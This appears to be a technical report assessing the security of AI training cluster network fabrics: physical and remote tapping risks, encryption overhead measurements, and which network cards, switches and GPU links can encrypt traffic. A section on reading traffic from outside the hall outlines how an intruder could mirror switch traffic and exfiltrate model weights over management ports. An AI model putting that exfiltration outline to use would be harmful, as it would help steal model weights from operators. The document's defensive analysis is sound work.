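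Even a single-tenant building admits people every day. Fiber connectors get dirty, and the small optical transceivers at the ends of cables fail. Over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 35 interruptions caused by network switches or cables, roughly two every three days. At the same rate, a job on 75,000 GPUs would have about three a day, not counting faults too minor to stop training. Someone has to go into the hall to replace the part, and that person often works for a contractor or equipment vendor.

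A technician with a reason to handle fabric cables is well placed to tap one. An optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fiber, needs no power and looks like ordinary cabling hardware. An attacker could also tamper with a replacement transceiver before it reaches the building.

CNSS deals with maintenance by controlling who works on the line and recording the line's state. Technicians who open an access point need clearance for the data accessible there, or an escort who has it. The agency has to recertify a route after modifying it. Where equipment and expertise are available, inspectors also measure the signal levels on a new line and compare later readings with the originals, because a tap may change the levels.

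Data hall operators could do something similar, because transceivers commonly report how much light they receive and a splitter would lower the reading on its cable. But a dirty connector would also lower it, and small drops are routine in a large fabric with tens of thousands of links. A splitter installed during a repair would be even harder to notice, because the newly changed cable would have no settled baseline for comparison. Escorts are more dependable, but only if they understand the work well enough to recognize an extra component.

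The claim that only vetted people enter the hall is usually an overstatement. A well-run operator can say that everyone who enters is vetted or supervised, which is what CNSS asks for. Whether that is true depends on how many contractors come in during a busy week and whether someone watches each of them.

### Reading the traffic from outside the hall

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that someone has to be in the hall to read the traffic. Although this is true of tapping a cable, traffic can be read through a switch from outside the hall.

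Network engineers log in to switches over the management network, usually from an office, or use software to manage them. Anyone who obtains their credentials, or finds a flaw in the switch software, can do the same from another country. In July 2024 the security company Sygnia reported that a China-linked group it calls Velvet Ant had attacked Cisco Nexus switches, which are widely used in data centers. The group used administrator credentials and a previously unknown flaw to run its own malware on the switches and control them remotely.

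An intruder with that level of access may not need malware to copy traffic. Data-center Ethernet switches commonly include port mirroring, a troubleshooting feature that sends a copy of each packet on a chosen port to another port. Some can also wrap the copies in a new IP header and send them to a distant address. On an InfiniBand fabric, an attacker would probably target the server that runs the subnet manager.

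Getting the data out is harder than copying it. A training fabric usually has no direct route to the internet, so the copies have to leave through the management network or through a server that also connects to the front-end network. These connections are slow compared with the fabric, but they may be fast enough to steal a model. At one gigabit per second, a typical speed for a switch's management port, sending the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes.

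The true figure would be higher. One switch may see only part of the model, and a fabric port can be hundreds of times faster than the management port, so the intruder would have to select some packets and discard the rest. But sharded training sends the weights across the fabric at every step, so the intruder could take a different part each time. The resulting copy would mix weights from different steps, but late in training, when each update changes the weights very little, it might still work nearly as well as the real model. An alert operator could notice the outgoing traffic or a new mirroring rule, but guards and cameras would not help.

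Classified networks are less exposed to this. NIST's catalog includes a control that prohibits connecting a classified system directly to an external network without an approved boundary device. Administrators of these systems also generally work inside controlled areas, so physical protection covers the remote consoles as well as the cables. An AI company that wants to rely on the same precedent would have to give the consoles it uses to administer its switches the same physical protection as the switches.

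Many clusters are far from this. RDP recommends trusting the fabric's physical boundary, but it also identifies the most common exposure on real clusters as management and tooling interfaces that are reachable from general networks. An attacker can use these interfaces to get around the boundary. RDP does recommend a separate management network that only administrators can reach, and following this advice makes a remote attack much harder. The safety of the plaintext then depends on passwords, software updates and firewall rules rather than on physical security.

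MACsec on every cable would protect traffic from a splitter or a tampered duct, but only end-to-end encryption would protect it from a compromised switch. This may be why *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to defend against the most capable state attackers, calls for encrypted connections between accelerators even in buildings modeled on those that hold classified intelligence.

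## What encryption costs in throughput and latency

Encrypting a fabric, whether link by link or end to end, uses some of its capacity and adds latency, and operators often give this as a reason to leave it unencrypted. Published measurements of the slowdown range from undetectable to more than fortyfold, mostly because the tests performed the encryption in very different places.

### Extra bytes, delay and lost bandwidth

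Encryption lengthens every packet by adding an authentication tag and a header that tells the receiver which key and counter to use. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes. *Securing InfiniBand Traffic with Bluefield-2 Data Processing Units* (Diamond, Graham and Clark, 2022) reports that IPsec can add more than 100. A RoCE packet carries up to 4,096 bytes of data, so the overhead on a full packet is about 0.8% for MACsec and 2.4% for IPsec. The overhead is much higher on small packets, since 100 bytes is 39% of a 256-byte payload, but transfers of weights and gradients are large enough to fill large packets.

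Encryption also delays each message while the data passes through the cipher, though in hardware this delay can be tiny. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes an open-source RDMA network card built on a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA). It reports that the card's AES encryption block takes 25 nanoseconds, about as long as light takes to travel through five meters of fiber.

Encryption can substantially reduce bandwidth if the engine that encrypts the data is slower than the network port. The port then sits idle part of the time, and every large transfer takes longer.

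### A simple cost model

Let T be the time that one training step takes without encryption, and f the share of that time that the accelerators spend waiting on communication. If encryption leaves only a fraction b of the bandwidth, the wait grows from fT to fT/b, an increase of fT(1/b − 1). If the step also depends on n messages sent one after another, and encryption delays each by d, that adds nd. Dividing by T gives the added share of step time:

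f(1/b − 1) + nd/T

As an illustration, suppose the accelerators wait on communication for a fifth of each step, so f = 0.2. If header overhead is about 1%, then b = 0.99 and the first term is 0.2 × 0.0101, or about 0.2%. If the engine runs at half the speed of the port, then b = 0.5 and the first term is 0.2 × 1, or 20%. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the engine's speed. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, steps that take 0.2% longer waste as much capacity as leaving 200 accelerators idle, while steps that take 20% longer waste as much as leaving about 17,000 idle.

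The added delay is usually small if the network card does the encryption. For example, suppose a model with 100 layers is sharded across a ring of 512 servers and runs three collectives per layer. Each collective takes 511 steps around the ring, so there are about 153,000 messages in sequence. If encryption and decryption take 25 nanoseconds each, they add about 8 milliseconds, or 0.08% of a 10-second step. With link encryption, each message would be encrypted and decrypted on every cable it crosses, so a path of four cables would add about 0.3%. Both figures overstate the slowdown, because training software overlaps many of these messages with computation.

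The model's main weakness is that it can badly underestimate the slowdown from a slow encryption engine. The formula counts only the communication that accelerators already wait for, but a slow engine can also make them wait for communication that previously overlapped with computation. Suppose a 10-second step contains 8 seconds of computation and 8 seconds of communication, of which 6 seconds overlap with the computation. Here f is again 0.2. At half the bandwidth, the communication alone takes 16 seconds, so the step takes at least 60% longer, compared with the 20% that the formula predicts. The formula works well for small overheads if the overlapping communication can take a little longer without delaying the step.

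### Encryption on the processor

Older measurements of encrypted high-performance networks often relied on encryption software running on the servers' processors. In *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020), Naser, Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues added AES-GCM encryption to MPI, a standard library that scientific programs use to exchange data between servers. They tested it on a cluster with both 10 Gb/s Ethernet and 40 Gb/s InfiniBand.

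When two processes sent 2-megabyte messages back and forth over InfiniBand, the fastest encryption library with reported results added 215% to the time. A single processor thread could encrypt and decrypt 1,384 megabytes per second, while the network could carry 3,023. The software encrypted each whole message before sending it and decrypted it after it arrived, so the encryption time was added to the transfer time. Dividing 3,023 by 1,384 predicts an overhead of 218%, close to the measured figure. On the slower Ethernet network, the same library added only 78%, because encryption ran at about the same speed but the transfer itself took longer.

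Encryption slowed full programs less. Over InfiniBand, it added 18% to 29% to the running time of the NAS benchmarks, a set of scientific workloads, depending on the encryption library. These programs spend much of their time computing, and with 64 processes on eight servers, many cores could encrypt at once.

These results are a poor guide to modern training fabrics, where sending data through the processor would give up much of the benefit of RDMA. Software encryption is also slow even when it uses many cores. In the *RoCE BALBOA* tests, all 16 cores of a server processor together encrypted about 3.6 gigabytes per second (29 Gb/s), and only with gigabyte-sized buffers. Part of the shortfall came from the way the test triggered the processor. Still, newer fabric ports run at up to 800 Gb/s, so software encryption would leave most of their capacity unused.

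### Encryption in the network card

Performance is much better when the network card encrypts the data as it passes through. The card can encrypt one packet while it sends another, so encryption does not reduce throughput as long as its encryption engine keeps up with the port. In the *RoCE BALBOA* tests, the card using AES encryption still filled a 100 Gb/s link.

Diamond and colleagues tested NVIDIA's BlueField-2, a commercial network card with its own small processors. They connected two of the cards with a 100 Gb/s cable and sent RoCE traffic between them, with and without IPsec. The encrypted traffic peaked at nearly 86 Gb/s, but the unencrypted traffic was only slightly faster, so encryption accounted for little of the gap below 100 Gb/s. The researchers chose not to use NVIDIA's tuning tool, which might have raised both figures. However, *RoCE BALBOA* mentions initial research in which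 BlueField cards could not use the full bandwidth when encrypting, so results may depend on the model and configuration.

A more recent test, reported in IOWN Global Forum's *Sensor Data Aggregation and Ingestion PoC Phase 2* (2026), used MACsec in a system that sends surveillance video to a GPU for analysis. NTT, NVIDIA, Red Hat and 1Finity built the system. Its servers exchanged RoCE traffic over 100 Gb/s Ethernet, and ConnectX-7 network cards handled the encryption. Turning on MACsec did not measurably change latency, the number of video streams the system could handle, processor load or the servers' power use. In a conventional version, which used the processor for networking, MACsec reduced throughput and increased latency at high loads.

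This test is closer to a training fabric than the MPI experiments are because the data went directly into GPU memory over encrypted RDMA. But it probably put only a light load on the encryption engine. The system handled up to 125 streams of compressed video at 15 frames per second. If each frame were half a megabyte, which is generous for compressed high-definition video, the streams would total only about 7.5 Gb/s. An engine running at a tenth of the port's speed could handle that. The test also measured latency for whole video frames, so it could easily have missed a delay of a few microseconds per message. It shows that encrypted RDMA into a GPU works and can add little overhead, but it doesn't show whether that holds when every port is full.

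The protocol around the cipher also affects speed, so a slow encrypted protocol doesn't necessarily have a slow cipher. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an encrypted transport for short requests and replies between servers. It uses the same encryption as TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and can use the same hardware support, but it achieved up to 41% higher throughput than TLS running over TCP, the usual combination. One reason is that TCP delivers everything in order, so a small message can get stuck behind a large one. Training traffic consists mostly of large transfers, so the gain may not carry over.

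### Encryption in a switch

Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues tried to encrypt RDMA traffic inside Intel's Tofino, a programmable Ethernet switch (*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, 2026). They measured at most 1.9 Gb/s, compared with 37.2 Gb/s for unencrypted RDMA between the same servers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of encryption, because the encrypted packets carried no more than 128 bytes of data, and small packets lower throughput even without encryption.

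Most of the slowdown comes from the switch chip's lack of encryption hardware. The switch replaces AES arithmetic with lookup tables and can complete only one of the cipher's ten rounds each time a packet passes through. Every 16-byte block therefore needs ten passes, so a 128-byte payload needs 80, and a full RoCE packet of 4,096 bytes would need 2,560. With 256-byte payloads, the switch dropped 18% of packets at a load of only 0.03 Gb/s.

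The design also provides weak protection. It uses a simple mode of AES in which identical blocks of data produce identical ciphertext, and it adds no authentication tag. The cable from the sending server to the switch still carries plaintext. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how link encryption affects throughput and latency in switches whose ports have dedicated encryption engines.

### Confidential computing and the fortyfold slowdown

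The highest published figures for encryption overhead come from research on confidential computing. Confidential computing usually requires encrypting data that leaves hardware-isolated memory, including data moving between a processor and a GPU or between two GPUs. The studies below measured these connections inside a single server, not traffic between servers over a training fabric.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with the GPUs' trusted execution environments (TEEs) enabled. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, they took 41.6 times as long.

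The training method required many encryption and decryption operations. In a ring of n GPUs, an all-reduce takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each one every GPU encrypts the data it sends and decrypts the data it receives. Each GPU therefore performs 4(n − 1) operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs. PyTorch also splits the gradients into groups called buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as each bucket is full, so that communication can overlap with the backward pass. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, or 1,704 operations per GPU. ResNet-50, a smaller image model, needed five all-reduces, or 60 operations, and its training steps took only 3.3 times as long.

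Each operation was also slow, because the researchers had to emulate the encryption. NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own AES-GCM code and ran it on the GPUs' general computing cores instead of dedicated encryption hardware. They checked the emulation against NVIDIA's real confidential mode on a single GPU, and the running times differed by at most 16%. But a single GPU does not exchange gradients, so this check did not cover the traffic that caused the slowdown.

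Finally, each training step had little computation to hide the delay, because GPT-2 XL left so little free memory that each GPU could process only one example at a time.

The researchers removed most of the slowdown by making the buckets about ten times larger. The number of transfers fell from 145 to 9, while the time encryption added to each transfer rose by 60%. Most of the slowdown had come from the number of operations n and the fixed delay d, and larger buckets reduced n. Steps for GPT-2 XL then took 3.03 times as long as without encryption. With sharded training on two GPUs, encryption increased the running time by 21%.

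### Confidential training on real hardware

Two companies that work on confidential computing have published tests with NVIDIA's actual drivers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on one server with eight B200 GPUs and changed only whether confidential mode was on. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, fine-tuned existing models on servers with eight H200 or eight B300 GPUs, with one run in each mode. The table shows their results as added time per step.

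| Test | GPUs | Training job | NVLink encrypted | Added step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Yes | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | Yes | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | Yes | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | No | 22% |
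| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | No | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | Yes | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Yes | 42% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Each step requires less computation but much of the same coordination, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the step time.

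Encrypting the links between GPUs seems to cause only part of the slowdown. Training on the H200 slowed considerably in confidential mode, even though that mode leaves the H200's NVLink traffic unencrypted. In Verma and Drean's measurements of individual exchanges between GPUs, confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange on the H200 and 10 to 15 microseconds on the B300, which does encrypt NVLink. For large transfers, the H200 kept 94% of its bandwidth and the B300 kept 89%. The comparison is imperfect because the GPUs are from different generations, but it suggests that link encryption reduces bandwidth by a few percent and adds very little delay. Verma and Drean attribute the rest of the delay to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware.

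Asad and Grunseid, in contrast, attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs, but their figures leave some room for doubt. In a test on four GPUs, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. (They give the drop as 10%, but these speeds work out to 16%.) With b = 0.84, the cost model would produce a 13% slowdown only if the GPUs spent about 70% of each step waiting on communication. That is a large share, though possible, since this job used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs. Other effects of confidential mode may have contributed. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds at least 12 microseconds each time the processor gives a GPU new work. On the newer GPUs, it also turns off a feature that lets the NVLink switches combine data.

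Encryption slows GPUs less when they run a finished model than when they train one. Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar figure, 98% of normal performance. Neither number is a good estimate for training, in which GPUs usually exchange far more data.

Confidential mode could slow training much more when a job spans more than one server. According to Asad and Grunseid, it blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the processor's memory on both sides. Software encrypts data on this path at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, while a 400 Gb/s network port can carry 50 gigabytes per second. If this path were the only bottleneck, b would be 0.2, and with f = 0.2 each step would take 80% longer. This is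 an estimate, because Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers. An emerging standard called TDISP would remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected environment, but their test system did not support it yet.

An operator can protect data crossing the fabric's cables and switches without confidential computing. A network card can read the data from GPU memory in the usual way and then encrypt it. This avoids the firmware delays and the detour through the processor, but leaves the data readable to the host's software.

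### Which costs come from encryption itself

Any encrypted fabric has to carry the extra headers and tags, which take up roughly 1% to 2% of the bandwidth with large packets. Encrypting and decrypting each message also takes at least a few tens of nanoseconds. Under the assumptions above, these overheads together add well under 1% to the step time.

Encrypting traffic at the port's full speed also requires hardware. In the *RoCE BALBOA* design, the AES block used 5% of the chip's programmable logic, more than the 3.4% used by the entire RDMA stack. An 800 Gb/s port would need an engine with eight times the throughput of that 100 Gb/s design. Chipmakers have to devote chip area and design effort to the engine, and operators pay for it in the price of the card, but a fast enough engine does not slow down training.

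The larger slowdowns come from particular implementations: a processor thread slower than the network, a switch without encryption hardware, emulated encryption on GPU cores, or confidential-computing software that sends data by a longer path. An operator whose equipment has one of these limitations would lose performance by encrypting, and replacing the equipment may be expensive. But these slowdowns are weak evidence of how encryption would affect a fabric with fast encryption engines in its network cards. Amazon says it runs such a fabric without any loss of performance.

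Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a large training run with fabric encryption on and off. The tests of network cards used 100 Gb/s links and a handful of machines, and those of confidential training used at most eight GPUs in one server. A large run could behave differently because all the accelerators have to wait for the slowest one. For example, a brief pause while a card changed keys would barely affect average throughput in a two-machine test, but it could hold up thousands of GPUs in a large run. An operator with suitable cards could measure the effect by running the same job for a few hours with encryption on and then off, and comparing the step times, including the slowest ones.

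## Whether the installed hardware can encrypt

Whether an Ethernet fabric can encrypt its traffic usually depends on which network cards the operator bought, because NVIDIA has advertised fast cards with built-in encryption since at least 2021. Native InfiniBand presents a technical obstacle because, as of late 2026, no standard or product appears to encrypt its traffic inside a data hall.

### Network cards

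NVIDIA's datasheet for the Ethernet version of its ConnectX-7 card (2021) lists hardware encryption for IPsec, TLS and MACsec. This includes IPsec over RoCE, which an operator could use to encrypt a RoCE fabric end to end. The next two generations run at up to 800 Gb/s, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (2025) and its *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* datasheet (November 2025).

| Card | Top speed | Encryption for network traffic in the datasheet |
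|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | IPsec, TLS, MACsec |
| ConnectX-8 | 800 Gb/s | IPsec, PSP, MACsec |
| ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s | IPsec, TLS, PSP |

All three generations support IPsec, but MACsec support is less certain. The ConnectX-8 datasheet lists MACsec. NVIDIA's user manual for the card lists it among the Ethernet standards, but the manual's cryptography section mentions only IPsec and PSP. The ConnectX-9 datasheet omits MACsec. According to that datasheet, the available features also depend on the firmware and software release. An operator who wants link encryption between cards and switches should therefore confirm support before buying.

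Even when a generation of cards supports encryption, a particular card may not. NVIDIA sells two ConnectX-7 cards with the same size, port and speeds, but one has cryptography enabled (MCX75310AAC-NEAT) and the other has it disabled (MCX75310AAS-NEAT). Of the three standard 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 cards that NVIDIA lists as in mass production, two have cryptography disabled.

Power consumption is an unlikely reason to choose the disabled version. NVIDIA gives typical power as 25.9 watts for the enabled card and 24.9 watts for the disabled one, though the enabled card might use more while encrypting at full speed. The difference in typical power would be 100 kilowatts across 100,000 cards, while a cluster with that many GPUs uses well over 100 megawatts. Price or availability could matter more. Vendors also sell equipment without encryption in countries that restrict encryption, which may be why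 NVIDIA makes both versions.

Some buyers may never consciously choose a network card without encryption but get one by ordering a standard server. A datasheet that NVIDIA published for Cisco's customers lists a dual-port 200 Gb/s ConnectX-7 with cryptography disabled as the card for two Cisco rack servers. These are general-purpose servers, so the datasheet is weak evidence about training clusters. Descriptions of training clusters often give the card's generation but not its part number, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a cluster's cards can encrypt.

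This problem may be going away. Every ConnectX-8 card in NVIDIA's parts list from March 2025 has cryptography enabled.

### InfiniBand

Even with cryptography enabled, a card sends native InfiniBand RDMA packets as plaintext, because MACsec, IPsec and PSP all need Ethernet or IP packets. Operators can run ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand and encrypt that, but RDMA transfers don't take this route. Many ConnectX cards can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet. For example, one ConnectX-8 model runs InfiniBand at 800 Gb/s by default, but can instead provide two 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports.

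Recent versions of the InfiniBand standard have improved security in other ways. According to the InfiniBand Trade Association's *What's new* (2024), Release 1.8 added a check on the destination an application gives when it sets up a connection, which is meant to stop a malicious program from sending requests to another program's connection partner. Release 2.0 followed on July 31, 2025. The association's *What's new* (2025) lists additions such as support for larger switches, faster links, and a security scheme with its own keys for the small probe packets that measure congestion, but does not list encryption of the data itself.

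NVIDIA does sell one InfiniBand product with encryption, the MetroX-3 XC, which connects data centers up to 40 kilometers apart. NVIDIA says the device encrypts traffic between them. This protects the cable between two buildings, where even supporters of the guarded-hall argument would want encryption, but not the thousands of cables inside each building.

In a presentation to the OpenFabrics Alliance, an industry group, Taranov described sRDMA, a research design published in 2020 that could encrypt and authenticate RDMA traffic inside the hall. The application gives the network card a secret key for each connection, and the card uses it to protect the packets. The design is compatible with native InfiniBand as well as RoCE. InfiniBand products lack encryption, but sRDMA shows that RDMA doesn't rule it out. Operators can't simply buy sRDMA, however.

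An operator with an InfiniBand fabric has two main alternatives. It can encrypt data on the GPUs before the network cards send it, but this takes computing time away from training and requires changes to the communication software. It can also convert the fabric to Ethernet. Many of the cards already support Ethernet, but the operator would have to replace the InfiniBand switches, and a large cluster can have more than a thousand of them.

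### Ethernet switches

MACsec needs support at both ends of a cable, so encrypting every link in a fabric requires switches that support it on every port. Vendors often support it on only some switch models or ports. Semiconductor Engineering describes MACsec's main role in AI networks as protecting links between data centers, and reports that manufacturers are moving it into the long-distance optical modules that plug into switches. These modules are built for longer routes than those found inside a hall.

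Switch chips can encrypt at very high speeds. Broadcom announced its Jericho4 chip in August 2025 with MACsec on every port and marketed it for connecting AI data centers over long distances. If that chip can encrypt traffic on every port, one designed for use inside a data hall could too, though the encryption circuitry would take up chip area and use power. Customers who rely on the hall's physical security have little reason to pay for it.

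If its switches lack MACsec, an operator has a good reason not to use link encryption, but it can still protect an Ethernet fabric with IPsec or PSP in the network cards. The lack of MACsec is therefore a poor reason to leave the fabric unencrypted.

### Scale-up links

NVIDIA's newer GPUs can encrypt the NVLink connections between them, but this feature took several years to arrive. For servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a confidential mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that attackers may struggle to get equipment that can decode NVLink because the technology is proprietary. That difficulty would deter an amateur but offers little protection against an intelligence agency.

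The next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed confidential computing on the B200 only for single GPUs, so customers could not yet use it to encrypt traffic between GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). After a later driver release, one customer reported in the thread that encryption worked on systems with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid used a configuration of this kind in their June 2026 tests.

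Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends this protection to an entire rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected system of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* calls Rubin the first platform with rack-scale NVIDIA confidential computing. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is now in production and that cloud providers including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

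On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, this confidential mode also requires an Intel or AMD processor with particular security features, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For a GPU to exchange data directly with the processor's protected memory, any PCIe switch between them must also support PCIe encryption. An operator could therefore own GPUs that can encrypt NVLink but be unable to use the feature in its existing servers.

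UALink, a scale-up standard backed by AMD and other companies, also has a security option that encrypts traffic between accelerators. The standard, first published in April 2025, doesn't require manufacturers to include the option, so a buyer can't assume that a UALink product has it.

None of these features encrypts the training fabric, so data that leaves a rack through a network card needs separate protection. But NVIDIA has encrypted NVLink at close to full speed, and each GPU's NVLink connection is roughly ten times as fast as its connection to the fabric. This suggests that encryption at fabric speeds is technically possible.

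### Ultra Ethernet

Because TSS is optional, a network card can comply with the Ultra Ethernet standard without supporting encryption. TSS is also incompatible with earlier protocols. Semiconductor Engineering expects cards that support only Ultra Ethernet to need just TSS, while cards that also support RoCE will need IPsec as well. The switches don't process TSS, so they need no changes.

Chip designers can already license the necessary parts. Rambus offers two TSS designs that run at up to 1.6 terabits per second, twice the speed of the fastest ConnectX-9 port. The first handles only encryption, for customers who already have the surrounding functions. The second also includes key management and the logic that decides how to treat each packet. A manufacturer has to build these designs into its own chip, so their availability doesn't show that anyone sells a card containing them.

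Ultra Ethernet cards have begun to appear. Broadcom announced its 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra card in October 2025 and advertised full-speed encryption using PSP. There is little public evidence of a finished card with working TSS. An operator building a fabric in late 2026 would be safer choosing a card with IPsec or PSP than counting on a future TSS product.

### Memory for connections and keys

A card with a fast encryption engine can still slow down if it handles too many connections. RDMA cards store information about each connection, or queue pair, in a small, fast memory on the chip. When this memory fills up, the card must fetch entries from the server's main memory, which is slower and uses bandwidth between the card and the server.

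*Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of each connection's entry at roughly 375 bytes. The older ConnectX-4 and ConnectX-5 cards have 2 megabytes of memory for these entries, enough for about 5,000 connections. In the paper's test, a server with a ConnectX-5 card read data from three other machines over a 100 Gb/s network. Throughput was close to the link's full speed with 16 to 256 connections but fell above 512.

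Encryption makes each entry larger if every connection has its own keys. Suppose a job runs on 512 servers with eight GPUs each, and every GPU has its own network card and connects directly to all the GPUs in other servers. Each card then has 511 × 8, or 4,088, connections, which would just fit in a memory with room for 5,000. Two 256-bit keys, one for each direction, take 64 bytes. Counters and other bookkeeping might bring the total to around 100 bytes, so each entry would grow from 375 to 475 bytes. The memory would then hold only about 3,950 connections, too few for this job.

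Many jobs need far fewer connections than this. In a ring, for example, each GPU exchanges data only with its neighbors. The problem is more serious for mixture-of-experts models, whose GPUs send data to many others. Hua and colleagues say that training these models often involves more than 10,000 queue pairs. However, their measurements come from a card several generations old, and newer cards may handle more connections before they slow down.

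PSP and TSS also reduce the number of keys a card has to store, though a card using PSP still has to store keys for sending. Chipmakers can add memory too. The number of connections therefore limits encryption on some cards but doesn't prevent it in general.

### How quickly operators can change the hardware

Network cards usually stay in a server until the operator retires it. Large cloud companies commonly spread the cost of servers over five or six years, so a cluster built in 2025 with encryption disabled in its cards could still be running in 2030. An operator could replace the cards sooner, since each costs much less than the GPU it serves, but the work would interrupt training on thousands of servers. The cards in dense racks are also often part of custom boards, such as the four-card ConnectX-9 board that NVIDIA supplies for its Rubin racks.

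Adding a function that the chips lack takes much longer. NVIDIA had strong commercial reasons to move quickly. It offered early access to confidential computing on Hopper in July 2023, but customers could not encrypt NVLink across eight Blackwell GPUs until after August 2025, and protection for a whole rack came with Rubin in 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the draft SL5 standard, also say that hardware security features "require years to develop" and urge AI companies to work with accelerator vendors while the chips are still being designed. The task force wants companies to be able to reach its highest security level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Six months might be enough to turn on encryption in cards that already support it, but it would not be enough to design a new chip, and probably not to replace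 a large InfiniBand fabric.

The choice of card therefore matters even to an operator that sees no need for encryption yet, because buying a version with encryption disabled may rule it out for years. The enabled version appears to cost little more.

The cipher that encrypts the traffic is built into the chip, but software or firmware often handles the key exchange. Buyers also have reason to prefer hardware whose key exchange can be updated, because Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet in December 2026. ConnectX-9 supports post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, for verifying its firmware and updates. This helps protect the update process, but the operator still has to choose a secure method for exchanging the traffic encryption keys.

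## Why switches that add up gradients need to read them

Some operators have a technical reason to keep the fabric's traffic readable, because their switches add up gradients as they pass through the network. This is called in-network reduction, and NVIDIA's version for InfiniBand is SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. A switch can't add up gradients that arrive as ordinary ciphertext, and faster encryption hardware would not change that.

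### Adding on the way through

Suppose servers A, B and C have each computed a gradient for the same parameter, with values 5, 7 and 9. A and B connect to one switch, C connects to another, and both switches connect to a third, the root.

1. Each server sends its value to its switch.
2. The switch above A and B adds 5 and 7 and sends 12 to the root. C's switch has nothing to add, so it forwards the 9.
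3. The root adds 12 and 9 and sends the total, 21, back down.
4. The lower switches copy the 21 to every server.

In a real job the switches do this for billions of gradients, packet by packet.

Adding up gradients in the switches reduces the traffic each server sends. Let Z be the size of the gradients and N the number of servers. In a ring all-reduce, each server sends (N − 1)Z/N in the reduce-scatter and the same amount in the all-gather, for a total of 2(N − 1)Z/N. With in-network reduction, each server sends its gradients once, for a total of Z. *Flare* (2021), a design for switches of this kind, gives the same total. For four servers, the traffic per server falls from 1.5Z to Z. For 512 servers, it falls from 1.996Z to Z, or almost by half.

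*In-Network Collective Operations* (Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in-network reduction would cut the duration of a modeled 8-gibibyte all-reduce from 352 to 151 milliseconds.

### Why ordinary encryption breaks the sum

AES-GCM encrypts data with a keystream, a secret sequence of random-looking bits. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the cipher flips the corresponding bit of the data. Suppose A encrypts 5 (binary 0101) with the keystream 0011 and gets 6 (0110), and B encrypts 7 (0111) with 1001 and gets 14 (1110). A switch that adds the ciphertexts gets 20.

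The servers can't recover the true sum, 12, from 20, even if they know both keystreams. If A and B had both started with 4, for a true sum of 8, the same keystreams would have produced 7 and 13, which also add up to 20. The authentication tags would fail too, since nobody with the key ever encrypted the number 20.

A ring all-reduce doesn't have this problem, because the servers do all the adding and can decrypt the data first.

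SHARP has its own keys, but like InfiniBand's other keys, they are access tokens and don't encrypt gradients. According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, one key protects the messages a central manager sends to configure the switches and network cards for SHARP. Another protects the messages these devices exchange to set up a particular job. The manager's key is the same across the whole subnet, so it can't use NVIDIA's automatic key replacement, which works only for keys that differ by port.

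### Trusting the switches, or moving the addition

Link encryption works with in-network reduction because each switch decrypts the gradients before adding them. But this exposes the gradients to anyone who controls a switch. Most SHARP users also can't use link encryption today, because native InfiniBand doesn't offer it inside the data hall.

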